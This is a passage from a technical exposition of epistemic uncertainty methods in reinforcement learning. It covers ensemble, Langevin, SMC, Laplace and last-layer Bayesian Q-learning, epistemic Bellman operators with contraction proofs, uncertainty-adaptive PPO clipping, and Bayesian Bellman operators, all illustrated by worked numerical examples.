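$$\big[(Q_{\theta_i}+P_i)(s,a) - r - \gamma\max_{a'}(Q_{\theta_i'}+P_i)(s',a')\big]^2.$$

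If the target for a familiar action is 5 and two prior functions give 2 and −1, the trained parts learn 3 and 6, and both sums equal 5. For an unfamiliar action, the trained parts have not learned to cancel the prior functions, so the sums usually differ.

The resulting disagreement distinguishes tried actions from untried ones better than it measures how well the agent knows an action. Suppose the agent has tried action C once and received a reward of 3. If all networks train on the same data without added noise, they can all fit that reward exactly and agree on 3. Resampling the data helps because some networks may not see the reward. Van der Vaart calls Bootstrapped DQN a crude form of Thompson sampling and says that prior functions lack a theoretical motivation as Bayesian priors for neural networks, but also acknowledges that more elaborate Bayesian methods often do no better than simple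 ensembles and are harder to implement and tune.

### Sampling the weights

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods change the weights at random in such a way that, over time, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Langevin DQN, as van der Vaart describes it, does this by adding Gaussian noise to the gradient steps of a Q-learning agent. In its basic form, a Langevin step is

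$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\theta\mid D,\theta') + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards a good fit, and the noise keeps them from settling there. A single chain may stay near one good fit and miss others, which would understate the uncertainty.

Van der Vaart's own method, SMC-DQN, uses sequential Monte Carlo to reduce this risk. It starts with an ensemble of networks drawn from the prior and processes each new batch of experience gradually:

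1. Raise the likelihood of the batch to a small power, so that the data have only a weak effect at first.
2. Give each network a weight according to how well it fits the batch, and sometimes replace poor networks with copies of better ones.
3. Move every network with Langevin-type steps so that copies become different again.
4. Increase the power and repeat until the batch has its full effect.

The method also changes the likelihood of each transition to the average of its likelihoods under all the target networks, since the target can come from any network in the ensemble. If state 2 is worth 7 to one target network and 13 to another, values of 6.3 and 11.7 for state 1 are both plausible under every network's likelihood. However, the averaging happens separately for each transition, so one transition may take its target from the first network and the next from the second, which would be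 impossible under a single consistent belief about later values.

### A bell curve around the best weights

A Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights. Schmitt and colleagues use this form for all the weights of a network in Epistemic Value Estimation. They justify it with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate, though they acknowledge that neural networks don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. To sample a set of weights, the agent draws a standard Gaussian number $z_j$ for each weight and computes

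$$\tilde\theta_j = \theta_j + \frac{z_j}{\sqrt{n\,\omega\,f_j}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observed steps, $\omega$ is a scaling factor the designer chooses, and $f_j$ is a running average of the squared gradient for that weight. The algorithm adds a small constant to $f_j$ to avoid dividing by 0. A large gradient means that changing the weight would strongly affect the fit, so the data should determine that weight well. This method requires one extra gradient calculation per update, while an ensemble has to store and train several networks.

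At each learning step, the agent draws new target weights from this bell curve. The main weights therefore move towards an average of many targets, and the uncertainty of the next value can affect the spread only through $f_j$. In the simple version that Schmitt and colleagues tested, more uncertainty about the next value can shrink the spread when it should widen it. For example, in a table with one weight per Q-value, no discounting, and assumed return noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error is 1 if the next value is certain and 10 if samples of it have a standard deviation of 3. The average squared gradient is then ten times as large, so the standard deviation for the current value falls to about a third. Networks share weights between states, which makes the net effect harder to predict.

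### Bayesian regression on the last layer

A cheaper option is to treat only the last layer of the network as uncertain. The earlier layers turn a state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the Q-value is $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, with separate weights $w_a$ for each action. If the features and targets are fixed, ordinary Bayesian linear regression gives the exact posterior over $w_a$. With a prior variance of $s_0^2$ for each weight, its covariance is

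$$\Big(\frac{I}{s_0^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i\phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where the sum covers the states in which the agent took action $a$. Many visits to states with similar features make the covariance small. The targets do not appear in the formula, so for any one set of target weights, an agent that has taken the step from state 1 to state 2 many times will be confident about state 1 even if it knows nothing about state 2.

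Successor Uncertainties, a method by Janz and colleagues, avoids this by using rewards instead of targets as the labels. The features depend on state and action, and the expected reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$. The agent learns a second list, $\psi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of all future features under its policy. The Q-value is $\psi(s,a)^\top w$. If the posterior covariance of $w$ is $\Sigma_w$, the variance of the Q-value is $\psi^\top\Sigma_w\psi$.

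For the chain of ten small rewards, each with an independent variance of 0.001, $\psi$ at the start is a list of ten ones, and the formula gives the correct total variance of 0.01. The same weights $w$ determine every Q-value, so the method also keeps the correlations between Q-values. But $\psi$ is a point estimate, so the method leaves out uncertainty about transitions. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate the total uncertainty as a result.

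### The target-update problem

Methods that use the shared likelihood produce a posterior over $\theta$ for given target weights $\theta'$. The agent is uncertain about those too, so it needs a distribution over them, and it gets one by copying its latest beliefs. Van der Vaart and colleagues write the idealised procedure in terms of Q-values. In round $k$, the agent averages the posterior over the possible targets $q'$,

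$$p^{(k)}_{\text{main}}(Q\mid D) = \int p(Q\mid D,q')\,p^{(k)}_{\text{target}}(q')\,dq',$$

then sets $p^{(k+1)}_{\text{target}} = p^{(k)}_{\text{main}}$ and infers again from the same data. Bootstrapped DQN approximates the average with one target per network, and Epistemic Value Estimation with one random sample at a time.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the prior and the data determine the posterior. Here the result also depends on the target distribution, which comes from an earlier round. Van der Vaart and colleagues call the copying step "mathematically unsupported" because it treats a distribution that depends on the targets as a distribution of the targets. If different starting distributions lead to different answers, the agent has no posterior that depends only on its prior and data.

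The procedure can work well. For the machine that always pays 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the posterior for a given target $q'$ has a mean of $1 + 0.9q'$ and a variance of 0.1. If the initial value is 0 with no variance, the mean rises towards 10, just as a single estimate does under the ordinary Bellman operator. The variance rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.25, and approaches 0.53. Any other starting mean and variance lead to the same limits.

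It can also fail on data that look harmless. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and values state 1 at $w$ and state 2 at $2w$. The data contain a great many steps from state 1 to state 2, all without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a target weight $w'$, the posterior concentrates at $0.9 \times 2w' = 1.8w'$. Two agents with the same data and likelihood can then end up with very different uncertainty. An agent that starts out certain that the weight is 0 stays certain. If an agent's initial belief has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation grows to 1.8 after one round, 3.24 after two, and more than 350 after ten.

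Changing the targets also makes the current sample of networks outdated. SMC-DQN therefore follows each target update with another round of sequential Monte Carlo to gradually move the ensemble from the posterior for the old targets to the posterior for the new ones. Van der Vaart tested this step on a 30 × 30 version of the Deep Sea grid. Without it, the agent found the reward later on average and less reliably. This suggests that the correction matters in practice, but the correction keeps the networks consistent only with the current targets, and the test does not show that the repeated updates will converge. Van der Vaart and colleagues prove convergence for a class of such procedures by treating each round as a Bellman operator on distributions. Fellows and colleagues object that the result is not a posterior over values at all.

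## Epistemic Bellman operators and their convergence

Repeatedly copying an agent's latest beliefs into its targets gave a stable answer for the always-paying machine, but for the single-weight network the uncertainty kept growing. To find a condition that guarantees convergence, van der Vaart and colleagues ask when one full round of inference and copying is a contraction on beliefs.

### The operator

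Let $P$ be the agent's current belief about the whole table of Q-values. An epistemic Bellman operator turns it into a new belief as follows:

1. Draw a table $Q$ from $P$.
2. Apply an ordinary Bellman operator $B$ to the table.
3. Add random noise $\varepsilon$, drawn independently of $Q$.
4. Take the distribution of the results over all possible draws.

In symbols, where "Law" means the distribution of a random quantity,

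$$\mathcal{B}P = \mathrm{Law}\big(B(Q) + \varepsilon\big), \qquad Q \sim P.$$

The noise represents local uncertainty, and the draw of $Q$ brings in the uncertainty about later values.

This form follows from the Gaussian likelihood that many neural-network methods share, if the agent stores its values in a table and has a Gaussian prior. Suppose the agent has run the always-paying machine ten times, its prior for the machine's value has mean 0 and variance 1, and it assumes that temporal-difference errors have variance 1. For a given target value $q'$, it has in effect seen the number $1 + 0.9q'$ ten times, and the prior counts as one more observation of 0. The posterior mean is therefore $\tfrac{10}{11}(1 + 0.9q')$ and the posterior variance is $\tfrac{1}{11}$. The variance is the same for every $q'$, so the posterior is a function of the target plus independent noise. The function is a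 Bellman operator that the prior pulls towards 0, and it multiplies differences between targets by about 0.82.

The noise has to be independent of the table $Q$, which rules out some kinds of uncertainty. If an agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities, the size of the resulting error in the Q-value depends on $Q$, because the error is large when the next states differ greatly in value and zero when they all have the same value. The methods with the Gaussian likelihood avoid this problem because they keep no separate belief about transition probabilities.

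### Why the beliefs converge

Imagine two agents with the same data but different beliefs, $P_X$ and $P_Y$. To show that the operator is a contraction, one has to show that a single application brings the beliefs closer in Wasserstein distance. Here the distance between two tables is the largest gap in any entry, and the Wasserstein distance compares beliefs about entire tables. The proof has four steps:

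1. Draw a table $X$ from the first belief and a table $Y$ from the second, in pairs that make the tables as close as possible on average. The average of $\|X-Y\|^\ell$ is then the Wasserstein distance of order $\ell$, raised to the power $\ell$.
2. Apply $B$ to both tables and add the same draw of $\varepsilon$ to both. The results are $B(X)+\varepsilon$ and $B(Y)+\varepsilon$. Sharing the noise links the two results but does not change the distribution of either, so they still follow the new beliefs $\mathcal{B}P_X$ and $\mathcal{B}P_Y$.
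3. Subtract one result from the other. The noise cancels and leaves $B(X)-B(Y)$, which is at most $\gamma\|X-Y\|$ because $B$ is a contraction.
4. The Wasserstein distance uses the best possible pairing, so it can't exceed the average distance under this one.

Together these steps give

$$W_\ell(\mathcal{B}P_X,\mathcal{B}P_Y)^\ell \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|B(X)-B(Y)\|^\ell \;\le\; \gamma^\ell\, W_\ell(P_X,P_Y)^\ell.$$

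For example, suppose one agent is certain that the machine is worth 0 and another is certain that it is worth 20. With Gaussian noise, they end up with equally wide bell curves centred on 1 and 19, so the gap shrinks as it did between single guesses. If the agents had drawn separate noise, their sampled values would also have differed by chance, and the bound would have contained an extra term that does not shrink.

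By Banach's theorem, the operator has a unique fixed point, and repeated application converges to it if the initial belief and the noise both have a finite $\ell$-th moment. The published theorem covers all distributions, but this condition is needed because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions with very heavy tails can be infinite. The result holds for every order $\ell \ge 1$ and every $B$ that is a contraction on tables, and the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian or have a mean of zero.

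*A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Amortila, Precup and colleagues, 2020) used shared randomness earlier. There, the uncertain quantity is the estimate of an ordinary learning algorithm with a constant learning rate $\alpha$. The estimate never settles, because each new transition pushes it up or down, but its distribution converges. The proof uses two runs of the algorithm on the same transitions, so that the rewards cancel in the difference between their estimates. Each update multiplies the distance between the two distributions by at most $1-\alpha+\alpha\gamma$, which is 0.99 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

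With a learning rate of 1 and a fixed policy, the limit in that analysis is the return distribution, whose spread is entirely aleatoric. Nearly the same proof therefore establishes convergence for a distribution that reflects randomness in the returns and for one meant to reflect uncertainty about the Q-values. Whether the spread produced by an epistemic Bellman operator is actually epistemic depends on what the designer puts into the noise.

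### The mean and covariance for a fixed policy

When the policy is fixed, the Bellman operator is affine, which means that it multiplies the table by a matrix and adds a constant. Write it as $B(Q) = AQ + b$, where $b$ contains the rewards and $A$ is $\gamma$ times the matrix of probabilities of the next state and action. At the fixed point, $Q$ and $AQ + b + \varepsilon$ have the same distribution, so they have the same mean. If the noise has a mean of zero, then

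$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = A\,\mathbb{E}[Q] + b.$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation. Its only solution is the ordinary Q-function, so the uncertainty does not shift the estimates.

For the covariance, let $D$ be the difference between a sampled table and the mean. One application turns $D$ into $AD + \varepsilon$. Multiplying this by its own transpose and averaging gives four terms, but the two that combine $D$ with $\varepsilon$ vanish, because the noise is independent and has a mean of zero. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the Q-values and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ that of the noise, the fixed point satisfies

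$$\Sigma = A\Sigma A^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon.$$

van der Vaart and colleagues solve this equation by stacking the columns of each matrix into one long vector, written Vec:

$$\mathrm{Vec}(\Sigma) = (I - A\otimes A)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Vec}(\Sigma_\varepsilon).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, a matrix that contains every product of two entries of $A$. The inverse exists because all eigenvalues of $A$, and hence of $A\otimes A$, are smaller than 1 in absolute value. With a single Q-value, $A$ is just $\gamma$ and the formula becomes $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. A noise variance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 give $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.53$, the limit that the machine's variance approached earlier.

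The formula is practical only for small problems. With 30 states and 5 actions there are 150 Q-values, and $A\otimes A$ has about 500 million entries. One can instead start from any covariance and apply the recursion for $\Sigma$ repeatedly, which needs only 150 by 150 matrices.

Unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues, this recursion tracks how errors in different Q-values are correlated. It can therefore compute the variance of an average of next values, rather than the average of their variances. In the earlier example, when the chance of reaching the good state is known to be 0.4, the recursion gives the correct variance of 0.0064, while the uncertainty Bellman equation gives 0.016.

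### One state and two actions

van der Vaart illustrates both results with an environment that has one state and two actions. The actions pay about 0.052 and −0.708, and both lead back to the same state. The policy picks them with probabilities 0.435 and 0.565, and the noise is independent for each action, with a variance of 0.2.

The average reward per step is $0.435 \times 0.052 - 0.565 \times 0.708 \approx -0.377$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state is therefore worth −3.77. The two Q-values are $0.052 - 0.9 \times 3.77 \approx -3.35$ and $-0.708 - 0.9 \times 3.77 \approx -4.11$.

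For the variances, let $v$ be the variance of the state's value, which is the average of the two Q-values weighted by the policy. In each application, both Q-values receive 0.9 times the same sampled state value, and each also receives its own noise. So

$$v = 0.81\,v + 0.2\,(0.435^2 + 0.565^2),$$

which gives $v \approx 0.535$. Each Q-value has a variance of $0.81 \times 0.535 + 0.2 \approx 0.63$. The covariance comes only from the shared part and is about 0.43, so the correlation is $0.43/0.63 \approx 0.68$.

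The initial belief in the illustration has means of 0, variances of 2 and no correlation. With the same discount factor, the belief changes like this:

| Applications | Mean, action 1 | Mean, action 2 | Variance of each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.71 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −1.05 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 10 | −2.03 | −2.79 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −3.35 | −4.11 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

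The correlation appears after a single application, because both actions lead to the same uncertain future. It matters for Thompson sampling, where the choice depends only on the difference between the two actions' values. The shared uncertainty cancels in that difference and leaves a standard deviation of 0.63. A sampled table then ranks the worse action first about 11% of the time. An agent that stored the two variances but treated the values as independent would rank it first about 25% of the time.

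### Choosing the best action

To find the best policy, an agent uses the optimal Bellman operator as $B$. The contraction proof still applies, because it requires only that $B$ is a contraction on tables. Each sampled table has its own best next action, and the operator takes the maximum within that table before it forms a distribution. If two paired tables differ by at most 0.02 in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most 0.02. The operator for return distributions lacks this guarantee because it chooses actions by comparing the means of whole distributions.

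Taking the maximum inside each table makes the fixed point overestimate the values. Suppose that a single state has two actions, which both give a reward of 0 and lead back to the same state, so every policy is worth 0. Let the noise again have a variance of 0.2 and the discount factor be 0.9. The larger of two independent noise terms averages 0.25. Each application of the operator adds this amount to the expected maximum, so the maximum settles at an average of $0.25/(1-0.9) \approx 2.5$ and each Q-value at about 2.3. With five actions, the Q-values would average about 4.7, because the largest of five noise terms has a higher average than the larger of two.

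The error always goes in this direction. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so the mean table at the fixed point is at least as large as the table that the optimal Bellman operator makes from it. Applying that operator again and again can then only lower the table further, and it ends at $Q^*$. The mean is therefore never below $Q^*$. Amortila and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for ordinary Q-learning with a constant learning rate. Thompson sampling can't earn more than the optimal policy, so the mean also never falls below that policy's true value. (The published inequality is strict whenever the noise can be positive, but it also needs noise that can change which action looks best. With only one action, noise with a mean of zero causes no overestimation.)

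### Two samples instead of one

Double Q-learning reduces the same problem in ordinary Q-learning by letting one estimate choose the action and another evaluate it. van der Vaart and colleagues carry the idea over by drawing two independent tables from the belief. The table $Q'$ chooses the next action in each state, and $Q$ supplies its value:

$$\mathcal{B}_2P = \mathrm{Law}\big(R + \gamma T^{\pi_{Q'}}Q + \varepsilon\big), \qquad Q, Q' \sim P.$$

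$R$ is the table of rewards, $\pi_{Q'}$ is the policy that takes the best action according to $Q'$, and $T^{\pi_{Q'}}$ averages over the next states and the actions this policy takes there. An action that looks good in $Q'$ by luck is no more likely than any other to look good in $Q$. In the example where everything is worth 0, the two actions are equally likely to be chosen, and the chosen action's value in $Q$ is unbiased, so a mean of 0 stays at 0.

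More generally, because the tables are independent, the mean of any fixed point satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for the random policy that draws a new table for every choice. The mean is therefore the true value of this policy, which is a form of Thompson sampling, and it can be lower than $Q^*$.

van der Vaart tested both operators in a random environment with 30 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. All the algorithms received the true rewards and transition probabilities, so any bias had to come from the way they handled the noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 2. To sample from the fixed point, the program starts with a table of zeros, applies the optimal Bellman operator, adds fresh noise and repeats. The table never settles, but its distribution does, so after enough rounds it is almost exactly a draw from the fixed point. A standard Monte Carlo sampler,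 which drew tables from the corresponding likelihood, served as a comparison.

With one sample, both methods overestimated the value of the Thompson sampling policy in proportion to the noise. With two samples, the bias disappeared in both. Each result is an average over ten experiments. The program for the double version keeps two tables that choose actions for each other, which makes them dependent after the first round. It therefore only approximates an operator that draws two independent tables each time.

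van der Vaart and colleagues conjecture that the double-sample operator is also a contraction under the same assumptions, and report that the values converged in their experiments. The conjecture is false in that form, as an example with one state and two actions shows. Both beliefs in the example are certain that action 1 is worth 0. One holds that action 2 is equally likely to be worth 10 or −0.1, and the other that it is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1. Half of the probability has to move by 0.2, so the Wasserstein distance between the beliefs is 0.1.

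Under the belief with −0.1, action 2 has the higher value in the choosing table only half the time, and the expected next value is about 2.5. Under the belief with 0.1, it always does, and the expected next value is about 5. After discounting, the means differ by about 2.3, so the distance grows more than twentyfold. The single-sample operator would reduce it to 0.045.

Amortila and colleagues state a contraction for double Q-learning, but their proof has a gap in the same place. It bounds the difference between the two evaluations as though both runs had chosen the same next action.

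The beliefs might still converge without a contraction, since the added noise smooths out abrupt switches like the one in the example. A related analysis gives a reason to doubt that they always reach the same limit. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, study an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. State 1 pays 1 forever and is worth 100. In state 0, staying pays 1.1 and moving to state 1 pays 1, so the best policy stays and earns 110. With random errors between −1 and 1 in the learned Q-values, three values of state 0 reproduce themselves on average:

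| Value of state 0 | Chance of staying |
|---|---|
| 110.0 | 100% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 100.162 | 62.2% |

If the agent thinks state 0 is worth 110, staying looks better by 10, and the errors are too small to reverse that ranking. If it thinks the state is worth about 100, the two actions look almost equal. The errors then often make it leave, which keeps the value of staying low. Ren and colleagues compare the two lower values to saddle points, near which learning can get stuck, though not necessarily forever. Their model tracks a single expected value from round to round, while the epistemic operator tracks a whole distribution, so the example does not prove that the operator has several fixed points. But in both, a low estimate leads to poor choices, which in turn keep the estimate low.

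### Clipping policy updates according to uncertainty

The theorem covers any contraction, including the estimates of return in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. PPO collects a batch of experience and uses it for several updates. For each action it estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. The estimate is a sum of temporal differences along the trajectory,

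$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight of later differences fades. For a fixed policy, the corresponding update of the values shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With the experiments' settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this factor is about 0.83.

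PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how far one batch of data can change the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. The algorithm maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces values outside the given range with its nearest end. If $c = 0.2$ and a good action had a probability of 0.5, the agent gains nothing from raising it above 0.6.

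van der Vaart and colleagues make this limit depend on epistemic uncertainty. Five value networks each estimate the advantage, and the agent uses their average to update the policy. The standard deviation $U_t$ of the normalised estimates measures their disagreement. The agent replaces $c$ with $c\,\varphi(U_t)$, where

$$\varphi(u) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac32\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-15(0.3-u)}}.$$

When the networks agree completely, $\varphi$ is almost 2, and a base value of 0.2 becomes about 0.4. The same base value becomes 0.25 at a disagreement of 0.3, and 0.1 under strong disagreement. For the good action above, the highest probability worth aiming for would be about 0.7 when the networks agree and 0.55 when they disagree strongly. A variant that needs less compute trains one value network and gets the other estimates by sampling weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained ones,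 as Epistemic Value Estimation does.

The researchers compared both variants with PPO at fixed values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in 17 small environments, using 20 random seeds per environment. The ensemble version beat all three fixed settings in Pong, Acrobot and FourRooms. In nearly all the other environments it matched or beat the best fixed setting, even though that setting was 0.1 in some and 0.4 in others. It was slightly behind in DiscountingChain, and no agent reliably solved a 15 × 15 version of Deep Sea. The bell-curve variant matched or beat ordinary PPO in most environments but did clearly worse in Breakout and Asterix. In FourRooms, the measured uncertainty was high in places the current policy rarely visits, as it should be.

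Adapting the clipping range without searching over fixed values is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that epistemic uncertainty caused the gains. The ensemble version also averages five advantage estimates where ordinary PPO has one, and the comparison includes no agent with five networks and fixed clipping. Van der Vaart picked the function $\varphi$ by hand and scaled it to keep the average clipping range in Acrobot roughly unchanged. The bell-curve variant was tuned using only results from FourRooms.

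Other signals can also guide the clipping. *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (2026) adjusts it according to the policy's confidence in its action and the size of the advantage. Versions of this method did best in LunarLander and Acrobot, while ordinary PPO remained competitive in CartPole. *ESPO* (2025), a method for training language models, encourages exploration by widening the clipping range, which allows larger updates, where the policy's entropy is high. Entropy is high when many next words have similar probabilities, which can happen even when the agent knows that several options are equally good. It therefore differs from epistemic uncertainty, which the epistemic version uses to narrow the range and avoid acting on unreliable estimates.

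### Which distribution the procedure reaches

Convergence guarantees that the final belief does not depend on the initial one, but that final belief may still be an unreasonable response to the data.

Without noise, for instance, the fixed point has no spread. Suppose two members of an ensemble value the always-paying machine at 7 and 13, and each trains on its own target. Their values become 7.3 and 12.7 after one round, and after 44 rounds they differ by less than 0.06. The contraction that makes the final belief independent of the initial one also removes this disagreement, so any lasting spread must come from noise. Van der Vaart and colleagues present Bootstrapped DQN as an approximation to their operator in which each network keeps only the centre of its new distribution. Without another source of variation, the ensemble's uncertainty about actions the agent has tried will therefore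 vanish, however little data there is.

The fixed point may also differ from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. In the earlier example, the agent has seen the machine pay 1 ten times, with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and an assumed error variance of 1. Each round replaces the mean $m$ with $\tfrac{10}{11}(1+0.9m)$, which settles at 5. But the machine's value before a run and its value afterwards are the same unknown number. If the likelihood treats them as the same, as Engel and colleagues do, each observation is evidence that $(1-0.9)Q$ is close to 1. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior mean of only 0.91, because ten noisy observations of a tenth of the value move the mean only slightly from the prior's 0. The true value is 10. Both answers are too low because the prior is poor, but the difference between them comes entirely from treating the target as a separate quantity.

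The conference paper therefore calls the limit a "posterior-like distribution". In an earlier workshop version, van der Vaart and colleagues concede that their approach gives a less accurate posterior than the model-based operator of Luis and colleagues, though it is closer to the model-free algorithms that people use. The size of the spread is also in question, because the operator draws fresh noise each time it returns to the same state. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* rejects the interpretation altogether and argues that such methods infer a posterior over Bellman operators instead of value functions.

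With neural networks, convergence is uncertain. The theorem requires the step from the target table to the new mean table to be a contraction. The single-weight network fails this condition because fitting the data multiplies its target weight by 1.8, even though the ordinary Bellman operator is still a contraction. A larger network may fit its targets more closely, but it still changes the values of some states when it is trained on others, and the proof does not limit these changes. The theorem also assumes a fixed data set, while an exploring agent keeps adding data, which changes both $B$ and the noise between rounds.

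## The view that the uncertainty is about the Bellman operator

Suppose an agent runs the always-paying machine a thousand times while its estimate of the machine's value stays at 4. Every run gives a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. If the agent treats these targets as measurements of the Q-value with noise of standard deviation 1, it becomes almost certain that the machine is worth 4.6, give or take 0.03, although the true value is 10. According to *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, the calculation is sound but researchers have misread its result. The agent has learned what the Bellman operator returns when its input is 4, so a posterior based on targets is a posterior over Bellman operators.

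### What a target measures

Let $\hat Q_\omega$ be the agent's current Q-function, where $\omega$ stands for its parameters, such as the weights of a network. A target is $b = r + \gamma\hat Q_\omega(s',a')$. The agent knows $\omega$, so chance affects the target only through the reward, the next state and the next action. Averaging over these gives the Bellman operator applied to the current Q-function:

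$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid s,a] = (T^\pi \hat Q_\omega)(s,a).$$

The machine survives each day with probability 0.8. If the agent values a working machine at 4, the target is 4.6 when the machine survives and 1 when it breaks, which averages 3.88. If the agent values it at 2, the targets are 2.8 and 1, which average 2.44. The true Q-value is about 3.57 in both cases. The distribution of targets therefore depends on the agent's estimate as well as on the machine, and methods that treat targets as samples of the Q-value do not account for this.

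A complete return is an unbiased sample of the Q-value, but collecting enough returns is usually impractical. The published version of *Bayesian Bellman Operators* points out that this approach is also circular for optimal Q-values, because the agent would already have to follow the optimal policy. The target $r + \gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_\omega(s',a')$ avoids this difficulty. Its average is exactly the optimal Bellman operator applied to $\hat Q_\omega$, since the maximum is over estimates the agent already has.

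### Building the posterior

The agent needs a second set of parameters, $\phi$, to describe its beliefs about the operator. The construction has five steps:

1. Choose a model $p(b\mid s,a,\phi)$ of how targets are distributed. Its mean, $\hat B_\phi(s,a)$, is the model's guess at the operator's output.
2. Choose a prior $p(\phi)$.
3. Compute a target for each of the $N$ recorded transitions, using the current $\omega$. Call the resulting data $D_\omega$ and apply Bayes' rule:

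$$p(\phi\mid D_\omega) \propto p(\phi)\prod_{i=1}^N p(b_i\mid s_i,a_i,\phi).$$

4. Average the guesses over this posterior to get the Bayesian Bellman operator, $B^\star_\omega(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\mid D_\omega}[\hat B_\phi(s,a)]$.
5. Look for an $\omega$ at which the Q-function equals this average, by minimising the mean squared Bayesian Bellman error, $\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(\hat Q_\omega - B^\star_\omega)^2\big]$.

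For the always-paying machine, $\phi$ can be a single number. After ten runs, with the same prior and noise as before, its posterior has mean $\tfrac{10}{11}(1+0.9\omega)$ and variance $\tfrac1{11}$. At $\omega = 4$ the mean is 4.18, which differs from the Q-function's value of 4. The two are equal only at $\omega = 5$. The prior still keeps this solution well below 10, but the solution rises to 9.1 after 100 runs and 9.9 after 1,000.

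The phrase "posterior over Bellman operators" is slightly too broad for this construction. A Bellman operator maps any Q-function to another, but $\phi$ describes only the operator's output for one Q-function, so the agent has to compute new targets and a new posterior when $\omega$ changes. In the published version, the prior and the model of targets could also depend on $\omega$, but this is optional.

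The model's noise may need something other than a Gaussian with fixed variance. In the breakable machine, the two possible targets are 3.6 apart when the agent's guess is 4, and their variance is about 2.1. When the guess is 2, the variance is about 0.5. A fixed variance can't match both, so observations will narrow the posterior by the wrong amount. The targets also take only two values, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. In later work on history-based Q-functions, Fellows and colleagues show more generally that the distribution of targets can be arbitrarily far from Gaussian even in simple environments, and they model it with a flexible neural network instead.

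### What goes wrong when the agent ignores the dependence

Changing $\omega$ changes the Q-function and, through the targets, also the posterior average. The gradient of the error in step 5 therefore contains both effects. Up to a factor of 2, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(\hat Q_\omega - B^\star_\omega)(\nabla_\omega\hat Q_\omega - \nabla_\omega B^\star_\omega)\big].$$

Methods that treat targets as fixed labels leave out the last term.

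Leaving out the last term can make the weights diverge, as it does in the earlier single-weight network, which values state 1 at $\omega$ and state 2 at $2\omega$. After many unrewarded steps from state 1 to state 2, the posterior average at state 1 is $1.8\omega$. The full gradient is $(\omega - 1.8\omega)(1-1.8) = 0.64\omega$, so descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.936 at each step and moves it toward 0, where the values fit the data. Without the last term, the gradient is $-0.8\omega$, and each step multiplies the weight by 1.08. Starting from 1, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.001 with the full gradient and about 2,200 without the last term.

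*Bayesian Bellman Operators* makes the more general point that the shortened updates do not optimise any objective, so they may not converge. The first claim is easy to check in a table with two entries. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 without reward, and state 2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The shortened updates move $Q_1$ in proportion to $Q_1 - 0.9Q_2$ and $Q_2$ in proportion to $Q_2 - 1$. If both came from one smooth objective, the effect of $Q_2$ on the update of $Q_1$ would equal the effect of $Q_1$ on the update of $Q_2$. These effects are −0.9 and 0, so no such objective exists.

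Yet these updates converge to the correct values, 1 for state 2 and 0.9 for state 1. An update that doesn't optimise any objective can still work if another property, such as contraction, guarantees convergence. Ordinary tabular temporal-difference learning also relies on such a property. The missing term matters most when the Q-function shares parameters between states and the contraction may fail.

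Keeping the term also has a practical advantage. Estimating the gradient without bias involves multiplying two independent estimates of an average. Older methods that minimise the ordinary Bellman error therefore need two independent next states from the same state and action, which an agent that can't rewind its environment rarely gets. Here the agent can instead draw $\phi$ from the posterior twice.

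### The consistency theorem

The central theorem says what happens to the posterior as the data grow while $\omega$ stays fixed. It makes three assumptions:

- The states in the data come independently from a distribution that covers the whole state space, or from a single long run that settles into a stable pattern of visits.
- The Q-function is bounded, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and the model of targets varies smoothly with $\phi$. The prior gives every region of parameters some probability.
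- A single value $\phi^\star_\omega$ fits the true distribution of targets best.

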